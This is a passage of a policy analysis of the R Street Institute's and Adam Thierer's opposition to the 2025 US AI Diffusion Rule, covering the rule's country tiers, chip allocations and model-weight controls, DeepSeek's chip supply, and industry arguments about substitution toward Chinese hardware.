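# The R Street Institute's critique of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule

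## What the AI Diffusion Rule required and why its authors wanted it

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have made exporters obtain a licence, or qualify for an exemption, before sending advanced AI chips or the most powerful closed AI models to any country. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wanted the government to cut the rule back, and its senior fellow Adam Thierer made most of the case for doing so.

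An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad, and governments usually enforce it by requiring a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on AI chips, the processors that companies use in data centres, often by the thousand, to train AI models and run them for customers. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called "weights", and anyone who has the file can run the model. A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and "closed" if the developer keeps them secret. BIS had controlled chips for years before the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had never controlled weights.

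### From China to the rest of the world

BIS began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, recounts that officials targeted parts of the semiconductor business where the United States and its allies were well ahead: the chips themselves, the machines that make them, the parts for those machines, and design software. Officials gave China's use of AI for military modernisation and surveillance as a leading reason. In October 2023 BIS updated the controls and began requiring licences for exports to a number of countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly because it was concerned that chips were passing through the region to China.

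The new rule extended that requirement worldwide. BIS announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it in the Federal Register two days later. As an interim final rule, it took legal effect at once, and the public could comment afterwards. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and data-centre operators had until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. Neither group had to comply in the end. In May 2025 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, said it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

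### Three groups of countries

The regulatory text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), requires a licence to send the listed chips "to or within any destination worldwide". Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thought this sounded more extreme than it was. In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*, a podcast recorded two days after the announcement, Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025) discussed how export regulators normally require a licence for everywhere and then write a hundred pages of exemptions. The rule's effect on a buyer therefore depended on which exemptions the buyer could use, and that depended mostly on the buyer's country. The rule sorted countries into three groups, which commentators soon called "tiers".

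Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers there could buy as many chips as they wanted after signing a one-time certificate. Their parent company also had to be based in a Tier 1 country, so a data centre in Germany with an Indian parent did not qualify.

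Tier 3 covered the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing policy of presuming that it would refuse any application for these countries. The parent company counted here too, so BIS would have treated a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Brazil as Chinese.

All other countries were in Tier 2, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Yemen and much of NATO, such as Poland and the Baltic states. Counts of Tier 2 countries disagree because the rule doesn't list them and defines the tier only as whatever remains after the other two lists. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, put the number at about 120. But subtracting the United States, the 17 Tier 1 allies that are United Nations members (Taiwan is not) and the 23 states on Gibson Dunn's Tier 3 list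 from the UN's 193 members leaves 152. The lower figure may leave out countries that already needed licences under the 2023 controls, but that is a guess.

### Getting chips into a Tier 2 country

BIS measured chips in "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed (in trillions of operations a second) by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Each Tier 2 country had a national allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. To turn that into a number of chips, divide it by the rating of one chip. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, used Nvidia's H100, the industry standard at the time, and his figures imply a rating of about 15,831 TPP:

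790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900 H100s

That many H100s would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. Because BIS fixed the allocation in TPP, it covers fewer chips as they get faster. Harithas calculated that it would cover 21,987 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,192 of the GB300s that were to follow.

The allocation covered the whole three years and did not renew annually. Exporters still needed a licence for chips within the allocation, but BIS would presume approval. Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would apply a "policy of denial". A government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with Washington. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet from the day of the announcement, described these agreements as aligning the other country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with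 those of the United States.

Suppose a university in Chile, a Tier 2 country, wants 500 H100s, which come to about 7.9 million TPP. *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), BIS's exception for small orders, let any one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. The university would sign a statement that it had not already used up its limit for the year and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user. The exporter would have to notify BIS before shipping, since advance notice applied from 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and send BIS a copy of the statement within 30 days of shipping. The order would not count against Chile's national allocation. The White House expected the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders to use this exception.

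A data centre in Chile with 150,000 H100s would have about 2.37 billion TPP, three times the country's allocation, so ordinary licences could not cover it even if nobody else in Chile bought a chip. The builder would need one of two trusted statuses.

A Chilean company would apply to become a National Validated End User. With that status, a company got its own limit in a given country, and its chips no longer counted against the national total, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The limit rose each quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). The company could not have finished its data centre before the second quarter of 2026, when the limit rose from 1.90 to 2.69 billion. BIS deliberately set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most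 advanced models to need, according to Gibson Dunn.

Alternatively, a company from a Tier 1 country, in practice a large cloud provider such as Microsoft or Google, could build the data centre as a Universal Validated End User. One approval would let it build almost anywhere outside Tier 3. It could put no more than 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any single Tier 2 country and no more than 25 percent outside Tier 1, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. To put 150,000 H100s in Chile within the 7 percent limit, the company would need the equivalent of more than 2.1 million worldwide.

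Holders of either status also had to meet many security requirements. They had to comply with FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's security baselines for cloud services, and pay an outside assessor to attest to their compliance every year. Their server areas could not have windows. They also had to vet staff for past work with Chinese state bodies, remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from their supply chains, and report an inventory of their chips to BIS twice a year.

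### The control on model weights

BIS built the control on weights the same way, with a worldwide licence requirement and exemptions. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, about ten times the scale of GPT-4. Heim said in January 2025 that no public model had reached that level. BIS would by default deny licences for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could keep their own weights in data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, provided the facility met the security standards. The control also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this or that foreign developers would hear of it.

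Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. In its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it would also not control a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if the closed model exceeded the threshold. The release of a stronger open-weight model would therefore free some closed models from control. Trusted operators could still let customers use a controlled model over the internet, because the rule restricted who could hold the model's weights.

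### The case for the rule

Chinese firms could get around the US controls on chip exports to China. As CSIS describes in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a firm such as Huawei could have another company buy restricted chips for it, or could rent time in a foreign data centre that had bought them legally. Most of the foreign intermediaries needed no licence. Heim stressed that developers can train models remotely on rented chips, so the government has to know who uses a data centre as well as where it is.

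The rule's defenders doubted that adding countries to the controls one at a time would work. After BIS required licences for the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, expected further controls to push it on to India, Latin America or other parts of Asia. It called this "whack-a-mole". A worldwide requirement leaves smugglers no uncontrolled country to move to. This argument for wide coverage seems to have some weight, though it does not by itself justify any particular cap. CSIS thought that the two January rules it examined (the other made chip factories check their customers) closed most of the loopholes, but that smaller quantities could still get out through the small-order exception and the national allocations. A buyer that had reached its yearly limit could order through another company,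 and BIS would rely largely on the buyers' own statements.

A second aim was to keep the largest clusters of chips in the United States and allied countries. In the rule's preamble, reprinted in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. If that is right, it matters a great deal where people can train such models, and chips are the part of the process that a government can count. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on AI security, made this argument in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, writing that computing power was the bottleneck for every major AI company, both for training models and for running them. It cited a count by the research group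 Epoch AI that found only three of the 29 known models trained at GPT-4's scale by January 2025 were Chinese. That fits the view that the earlier controls were working, but the count doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the controls and how much to China's other disadvantages.

IAPS also worried about theft. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without needing the chips, so looser security abroad could undo whatever the chip limits achieved. The rule therefore required foreign companies that wanted large numbers of chips to protect them, and the models on them, to an American standard, which included windowless server rooms and staff vetting.

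The government had already made one deal of this kind. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, wanted Nvidia chips and needed a licence under the 2023 controls. It got the chips after selling its stakes in Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and taking Microsoft as a partner. Sam Winter-Levy, in the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), reported that Microsoft and the administration considered the deal a success, but that the negotiations took months and frustrated most of the people involved. Officials wanted a standard procedure that could do the same for many companies at once. On this view, the rule replaced much of the red tape, at least for countries that had been negotiating shipment by shipment. But it was a new burden for the many Tier 2 countries that had needed no licence before.

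Janet Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), liked the rule's openness. Governments usually make such national security decisions in private, and the conditions on earlier chip licences had not been public. Under the rule, a company in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur could read in advance what it would have to do.

Few of these defenders wanted the rule exactly as written. Winter-Levy found much of its conceptual basis "sound" but thought it would need competent administration to avoid long delays. He also thought the rule made sense only if the United States reformed its permitting and energy policy so that companies could build the data centres at home. CNAS (2025), in an April comment, endorsed the security objectives and warned that even a short pause in controls could set off stockpiling and smuggling, but conceded that the rule's complexity had alarmed partner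 countries. IAPS asked for a "streamlined successor".

This reasoning assumed that Tier 2 buyers could not get their chips elsewhere. Nvidia and Oracle, which lobbied hard against the rule, said those buyers would turn to China. By Winter-Levy's account, officials replied that China could not yet meet its own demand for AI chips and so had few to sell. Heim had looked for evidence of Chinese exports and found very little. About 250 of the roughly 800 models in an Epoch AI database had known hardware, and he could find only two trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. A colleague's survey of data centres around the world had also found few Chinese chips. Egan compared this dependence to that on critical minerals, where Western governments had complained about relying on China for eight or nine years and had still not paid for an alternative. She expected Tier 2 countries to complain about American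 chips too but keep buying them. Heim cautioned that he was describing the market of January 2025, and said it should be reassessed in six months and then every year.

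## What R Street and Adam Thierer wrote about the rule

Thierer spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, before joining R Street. In its introduction to his *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the magazine Congressional Digest links his work to "permissionless innovation". This is roughly the view that people should be free to build and sell new technology without first asking a regulator, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear, using existing law where possible.

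Thierer disliked the rule, which is unsurprising because an export licence is a form of permission. But he said little about it, only a sentence in an essay, a short section of a filing to the White House and a few remarks in a podcast. Most of what R Street published in these months concerns export controls in general.

### What Thierer asked for

On 23 January 2025, eight days after BIS published the rule, Thierer reviewed Biden's AI policies for the R Street Institute. He criticised Biden's executive order on AI at length but didn't mention the rule. He seems to have turned to export controls because of the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 20 January it had released R1, a model that nearly matched o1, OpenAI's leading "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). Anyone could download R1's weights. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, which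 some market watchers attributed to R1.

Thierer responded with three essays. In the last, the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, he argued that the United States could not stop China from advancing in AI and should concentrate on staying ahead. The copy attached to his later testimony is dated 7 February, but that must be wrong, because he says a speech given on 11 February took place "last week". Under the heading "Export Controls Have Limits", he wrote one sentence about the rule, saying that it "could undermine U.S. leadership in advanced computing" and that the Trump administration would probably need to revise it. He expected hardware controls to keep a role "at least in the short term" because they created some obstacles for Chinese developers.

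Thierer took a firmer position on 15 March, when he filed comments for the R Street Institute in response to the White House's request for public input on its planned AI Action Plan. One of his six specific recommendations was to "avoid overreach on export controls". He wrote that the administration "must revise and limit these rules" to protect American leadership. He did not ask for repeal, and even some of the rule's defenders wanted a simpler version. He again accepted that "some hardware-side controls will still play a role". He didn't say what the revised rule should look like or discuss the country tiers, the chip allocations, the security requirements or the control on model weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the rule he would have kept.

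Elsewhere in the filing, Thierer advised agencies to regulate what AI systems do, not their inputs. Chips and weights are inputs, so this principle seems to count against the rule's whole design. Thierer did not make that connection, and his acceptance of some hardware controls suggests he allowed exceptions where China was concerned.

His colleagues on R Street's cybersecurity team, Brandon Pugh and Haiman Wong, filed separate comments for the R Street Institute (2025) the same day. They did not discuss the rule either, but they wanted the government to keep critical parts of AI infrastructure away from adversaries and to explore restrictions on foreign models such as DeepSeek's. R Street as a whole did not oppose restricting AI trade on security grounds.

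In *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a podcast by Frazier, Thierer and Patja (2025) that Lawfare published on 1 April, Thierer called the rule the biggest expansion of export controls in American history. He thought the new administration did not know what it wanted. Its hawks liked the controls, while other officials were hearing from companies that could not see how to operate under them. Thierer wanted more digital trade and more engagement with allies, and he worried that the administration's "America First" instincts worked against both.

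A week later, on 8 April, Thierer testified to a House subcommittee at a hearing on DeepSeek. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he told the members that "traditional containment strategies won't work" and that "analog era trade restrictions and export controls" would not contain all Chinese advances. He then gave an eight-point checklist that included open-source AI, energy markets, skilled immigration, a national framework to override state AI laws, and free speech. None of the points concerns export controls. He mentioned the rule only in the essay he attached as an appendix.

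### The argument, and how much of it is R Street's own

Thierer never sets out his case step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Export controls cannot stop Chinese progress in AI.
2. DeepSeek's R1 shows this, because the company built it while the United States was restricting chip sales to China.
3. Further limits on American exports therefore gain little, and they put American leadership at risk.
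4. The United States should out-compete China instead, and spread American AI at home and abroad.

Much of the wording comes from other people, though "overreach" is R Street's own word. The description of the rule as a "sweeping, interventionist framework" is quoted from Harithas's CSIS paper. The call to focus on competition and diffusion "instead of an expert-control-first approach" (presumably "export-control-first") comes from an article that Matthew Mittelsteadt and Keegan McBride published in September 2024, four months before the rule and R1, so it can't be a judgement on either.

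R Street says least about how export limits would damage American leadership. In the March filing, Thierer writes of "limiting American innovation", but a limit on selling chips to Chile doesn't directly limit what an American engineer can invent. The harm would have to be indirect, perhaps through losing sales that would have paid for research, or losing foreign customers to a rival. Thierer leaves this to a footnote citing John Villasenor's Brookings article, *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). Villasenor argued that the rule would reduce demand for American chips and give other countries a reason to build computing systems without them.

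That second effect is substitution, in which buyers turn to Chinese or other non-American suppliers because US products are restricted. It became one of the main objections to the rule. Substitution fits Thierer's outlook, and he cited someone who predicted it, but he does not seem to have predicted it of the rule himself. In the February essay he quotes a warning that restrictions would "promote a global reliance on Chinese technology", but the people he quotes were criticising a bill by Senator Josh Hawley to ban all trade in AI technology with China. His own prediction that Chinese systems would "fill that gap" is about what would happen if the United States restricted open-source AI, and the rule exempted open-weight models. He comes closest in the second DeepSeek essay, where he calls cheap Chinese hardware and software "seductive" to countries that want to build up their technology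 quickly, but he doesn't mention the rule there. R Street's *Testimony in Review*, its account of the April hearing, warns that China would fill a void because of poor conditions for AI development inside the United States.

The same caution applies to industrial policy, government action to steer which industries or firms grow, and where. Thierer had opposed it for years. In 2021 he and Connor Haaland wrote a study for Mercatus, *Does the United States Need a More Targeted Industrial Policy*, in response to calls for ambitious government schemes in semiconductors, AI and other high-tech sectors. Announcing the report on the Technology Liberation Front blog (2021), he warned that such schemes can steer public money into unproductive projects and lead to cronyism and even corruption. He and Haaland also called for a tight definition of industrial policy, writing that it has "intentionality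 and directionality", which separates it from science policy or economic policy in general.

The rule arguably met that definition, since the Biden administration wanted the largest clusters of chips to stay in the United States and allied countries. But R Street does not appear to have argued this between January and May 2025. Thierer told Congress in April that "costly and poorly targeted industrial policy gimmicks won't work either", and the "either" marked them as another mistake, separate from export controls. He didn't say which gimmicks he meant.

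Thierer's own proposals were mostly domestic. He wanted open-source AI to "blossom globally", but otherwise offered few specific ways to spread American technology abroad. The rule did not restrict open-weight models, so the government could have followed his advice on open source while keeping the rule.

### How DeepSeek got its chips

Thierer's argument relies heavily on R1, which appeared more than two years after the United States began restricting chip sales to China. He took it as evidence that such restrictions cannot hold China back. That may be because a good team doesn't need many advanced chips, in which case controlling them is mostly futile. But DeepSeek may instead have had plenty of advanced chips because the controls let them through, in which case tighter controls might have worked better.

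In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to the same April hearing, Gregory Allen explained how one large gap in the October 2022 controls arose. The controls covered chips that exceeded both a processing-power threshold and a threshold for interconnect speed (how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips). Officials expected that Nvidia would need years to design a chip for China that stayed under one of them. But Nvidia builds its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on its A100 to slow the interconnect, kept the processing power unchanged, and legally sold the result in China as the A800. It sold a slowed version of the newer H100 as the H800. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. The government closed the gap in October 2023, and in the intervening year Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion.

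DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, on H800s. Its well-known cost figure comes from multiplying 2,788,000 hours of chip time by an assumed price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning or the cost of running the model for users. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm the company's statement that it used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that its methods could reach the reported efficiency on that hardware. (On 2,048 chips, the run would have taken about 57 days.) The paper had no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. Thierer told the House hearing that nobody could verify the company's figures from public data.

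The training run used only part of what DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, seem to have owned. Allen passed on an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, which relied on anonymous industry sources:

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could legally sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
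| H20 | 30,000 | Still legal when R1 came out |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

If the estimate is about right, five in six of these chips were types that Nvidia could legally sell to China at some point. SemiAnalysis estimated the spending on servers at $1.63 billion. These figures suggest that the company still relied on advanced chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, didn't think so either. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim quote him as calling "the embargo on high-end chips" the company's main constraint. According to CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*, he also said in a 2024 interview that even the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing power as Western ones for the same result. Liang wants more chips, so he has some reason to complain about a shortage, but it would be odd for him to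 exaggerate his own inefficiency.

In both the February essay and the March filing, Thierer quotes Dean Ball, then at Mercatus, as saying that policy can reduce China's computing power but "cannot weaken the minds of China's finest researchers". Ball drew a different conclusion from Thierer's. Soon after that sentence in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), he wrote that R1 did not make the controls irrelevant and that "the opposite is true". He pointed to DeepSeek's A800 and H800 chips, and expected the gap to widen again as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, reached American data centres. He thought the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from building one good model, but could make it harder for China to run AI for millions of people. He believed most of the economic and military benefit lay in that wider use.

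Ball warned that the AI Diffusion Rule could make Chinese hardware more appealing to countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Thierer didn't quote this warning, though it would have helped his case against the rule more than the line about researchers' minds.

In the February essay, Thierer saw a "growing consensus that export controls cannot hold back China completely". The word "completely" makes the claim hard to dispute, and Ball would have agreed with it, but there was no consensus on whether the controls were worth having. The Internet Governance Project (2025) called DeepSeek the "clearest, most unambiguous failure" of the policy. Villasenor, in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), thought the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. The Foundation for American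 Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), published a day after Villasenor's article, called the view that controls were futile "shortsighted".

Lin and Heim answered the efficiency argument by writing that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. American companies could also copy DeepSeek's methods and apply them to far more hardware. Their argument seems right about who leads, but scarcity may still have pushed DeepSeek to find some of its methods sooner.

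Allen saw "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but rejected the idea that large numbers of advanced chips had become unnecessary. He judged DeepSeek's January models comparable to the best American models of the previous summer. Speaking to the subcommittee, he asked where China's industry would have been under a different American policy. Thierer's argument depends on the answer, which can't be determined from R1.

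Another problem with using R1 against the AI Diffusion Rule is that the rule mainly changed the treatment of sales to countries other than China. Nvidia had sold H800s to China directly and legally, so a worldwide licence requirement would not have stopped DeepSeek from getting them. The rule was relevant to R1 only to the extent that DeepSeek used smuggled H100s or data centres abroad. R1 is therefore weak evidence either that the rule would have failed or that the country needed it.

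The smuggling supports a better argument for R Street's position than the one Thierer made. Allen cited reporting on eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines, so that inspectors would find what they expected. Both Allen and the RAND researchers considered BIS badly short of money and staff. An agency that struggled to enforce the older controls might well have struggled more with a rule that covered the whole world. Thierer came close to this argument when he wrote that Chinese developers had "found ways to assemble enough powerful chips", but he did not extend the point to enforcement.

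Later reports about DeepSeek involve the route through third countries that the Biden administration had worried about. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a December 2025 report that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centres in countries that permitted their sale, waited for inspections to pass, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China for DeepSeek's use. Nvidia called the story far-fetched. Two months later a senior Trump administration official told Reuters, in *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells. If these accounts are true, DeepSeek still wanted the best American chips a year after R1 and would go to great lengths to get them. They don't settle whether the rule would have stopped the shipments, since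 the government had dropped it by then and the smugglers reportedly got past inspections.

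## How companies and other policy institutes opposed the rule

Thierer discussed the harm to American firms only in a footnote. Companies that sold chips and cloud services abroad explained it at length, some starting before BIS published the rule. On 19 December 2024, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, attacked a leaked draft in a blog post, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*. He suggested renaming the rule the framework "for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC", after four Chinese technology companies.

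### What the companies wanted

Nvidia put out a statement on the day of the announcement. It said officials had drafted the rule "in secret" and that the rule would do nothing for security, since it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. Nvidia proposed no amendments and looked forward to a return to the first Trump administration's policies. It had a great deal to lose, because it earned more from chips sold abroad than at home, according to Fortune (2025). (China supplied 17 percent of its revenue, but the rule left the controls on China as they were.)

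In *America Last?* (2025), Oracle's Glueck asked BIS to withdraw the rule entirely and start again with a proposal that companies could comment on before it took effect. "There is no AI crisis that can't wait 90 days," he wrote. Oracle was planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, a Tier 2 country, and Harithas thought this would probably exceed the rule's 7 percent limit for any one Tier 2 country.

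Microsoft asked for more limited changes to the rule. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that the government should drop the caps on quantity and stop putting friendly countries in Tier 2. He named nine, including Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. But he wanted to keep the security standards for data centres and give the Commerce Department enough money to enforce them.

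This would have suited Microsoft. The caps limited its growth abroad, while the standards were mainly a problem for others, because large cloud companies already had much of the necessary security in place. But Glueck thought the standards were unworkable. One part of FedRAMP High requires data centres to be under US jurisdiction, so by his count no foreign data centre complied. If he read it correctly, the rule set an impossible condition for the companies it was meant to let build abroad, which BIS can hardly have intended.

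The trade associations also stopped short of asking for repeal. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, called for a "significant rethink". TechNet, a network of technology executives, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to review and improve the rule. It wanted to keep several parts, including the exemptions for allied countries and the flexibility on small purchases.

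AI companies were divided over the rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and does not sell chips, supported it as a chance to "solidify and grow" the American lead.

### Complaints about how the rule would work

Almost every business group complained that BIS had not consulted it. In a letter to President Biden on 13 January, published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025), trade associations objected that BIS had not published a proposal first, as it usually would. The government had some warning of their views, since the CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, had joined four other associations in a December letter of concern. The public could comment until 15 May, but exporters had to start complying that same day.

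The Semiconductor Industry Association found problems with the rule that consultation might have caught. Chips often cross several borders during manufacture. Under the rule and a related one on chip factories, the association said, BIS would count the same unfinished chips against the cap of each country they passed through. In its example, chips with 0.9 million TPP of real computing power counted as 2.7 million. A country with a large chip-packaging industry could therefore use up its allocation without running any AI. Replacements for failed chips could also count against a country's cap.

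The association also pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same allocation. Because each cap was first come, first served, companies had a reason to apply early and ask for more than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. It objected as well to the treatment of more than twenty NATO allies as Tier 2 countries. (There were in fact 19.)

Some of the companies' numbers were less reliable. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Glueck claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 percent, but he showed no calculation. SemiAnalysis figures cited by Harithas put more than 75 percent of AI data-centre capacity in the United States and the other Tier 1 countries, where buyers faced no cap, so the claim is hard to believe. Glueck also divided the 25 percent of computing power that a trusted cloud company could place in Tier 2 by the 7 percent limit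 for one country:

25 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.6

He concluded that the rule in effect reduced about 143 countries to three and a half. Villasenor, writing for Brookings, similarly expected each company to concentrate on three large markets. But the rule did not require a company to use its full 7 percent in any country, and different companies could choose different countries.

### The substitution argument

Smith wrote that Microsoft's customers in Tier 2 countries already worried about whether they could buy enough computing power in future. Because a data centre is a long-term investment, a customer might look for another supplier well before its country reached the cap.

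Opponents expected buyers to pay for alternatives to U.S. technology. TechNet named Brazil, India, Israel, Iceland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries with the money and the motive to do so. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, thought that many countries, if forced to choose, would prefer whichever side offered uninterrupted access. He noted that only the United States was threatening to cut them off.

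Chinese suppliers would then gain customers and revenue, and Glueck expected this foreign demand to take the place of Chinese state subsidies. They would also gain software users, which may matter more in the long run. Developers write programs for a particular kind of chip, and switching to another means rewriting code and retraining staff. Harithas saw this difficulty as a reason for countries to stay with Nvidia, but it would also keep them with Huawei once they had adopted its chips. Smith, in Senate testimony titled *Winning the AI Race* (2025), compared this to telecommunications, where many countries built their networks on Huawei's subsidised equipment. Breaking Defense (2025) cited drones as another precedent, since Chinese models arguably spread around the world after the United States limited its own exports.

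Finally, American companies would have less to spend on research. Villasenor described a cycle in which foreign sales pay for investment at home, and that investment produces better chips and attracts talented people, leading to more sales. Castro added that each dollar spent on a Chinese chip instead of an American one moves research money to China.

This last step depends on the assumption that a sale blocked in Tier 2 is lost. Harithas expected many of the affected projects to move to Tier 1 countries, especially Australia. If a cloud company builds in Sydney instead of Malaysia, Nvidia still sells the chips. Malaysia would lose the project and Oracle might also be worse off, but the effect on American research could be small.

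Harithas thought people paid too little attention to another possibility, a "Third Way". Tier 2 countries might resent their dependence on Washington and jointly develop modest chips that were good enough for most uses. This would weaken American influence even if China had no chips to sell. It would also be slow, and Harithas admitted that the open chip designs these countries might use were at an early stage. Villasenor expected countries to build supply chains outside the reach of US law. This would be difficult for advanced chips, because American controls also cover many foreign chips made with American technology.

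### Did China have chips to sell?

Biden officials had replied that China was itself short of AI chips, and Just Security's *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework* made the same point. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Meyer (2025), in *Biden’s AI chip export restrictions give Trump a powerful weapon*, that it was hard to see Huawei competing globally in the short term if it could not meet demand at home.

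Harithas criticised the rule but gave some of the best evidence for this reply. Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. SemiAnalysis expected China to produce 1.8 million Ascends by the end of 2025, while American AI labs and cloud companies would deploy 14.3 million chips, most of them better, in the United States alone.

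Glueck responded to concerns about chip quality by arguing that buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since AI chips work in large groups. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video game. This is true up to a point, but it makes the shortage worse, because a buyer would need roughly six to eight 910Bs to replace one Blackwell.

If the speeds above are for 16-bit numbers, a 910B is rated at about 4,480 to 6,400 TPP. By a rough calculation, matching one country's allocation of 790 million TPP would then take about 123,000 to 176,000 of them, or 7 to 10 percent of the projected output. China could perhaps have supplied one or two favoured customers for political reasons, but supplying all of Tier 2 would have left its own companies very short of chips.

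Demand for chips in most Tier 2 countries probably would not have reached the caps. Malaysia was an exception. Harithas reported that the country's data-centre capacity was on course to reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, nearly half of it designed for advanced Nvidia chips. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, Malaysia's whole national allocation would use about 70 megawatts. Much larger projects would have needed one of the trusted statuses. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysia's capacity. Some of the business at risk was therefore Chinese use of American chips abroad, which the Biden administration wanted to limit.

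The argument that the rule would push buyers towards China depended on China having spare capacity, its chips being good enough for the buyer's purpose, and the caps being low enough to turn buyers away. Its biggest problem in early 2025 was China's lack of spare capacity. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked the government to base controls on a "verifiable assessment" of whether foreign chips were available in comparable quality and sufficient quantity. That seems the right test, but the association didn't carry it out. It cited news reports about Alibaba's overseas cloud business and a Huawei data centre in Egypt, neither of which shows that China had many advanced chips to spare. Smith told the Senate in May that China was starting to offer subsidised chips to developing countries, but he gave no quantities.

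The argument was more plausible over a longer period. Eitel thought efficient models like DeepSeek's might one day let China offer models and weaker chips together to countries under the caps. Harithas expected the rule to work only as long as complying cost less than switching, other chips remained too inefficient, and China's industry developed no faster than the US government expected.

### Disagreements about China, and how R Street compared

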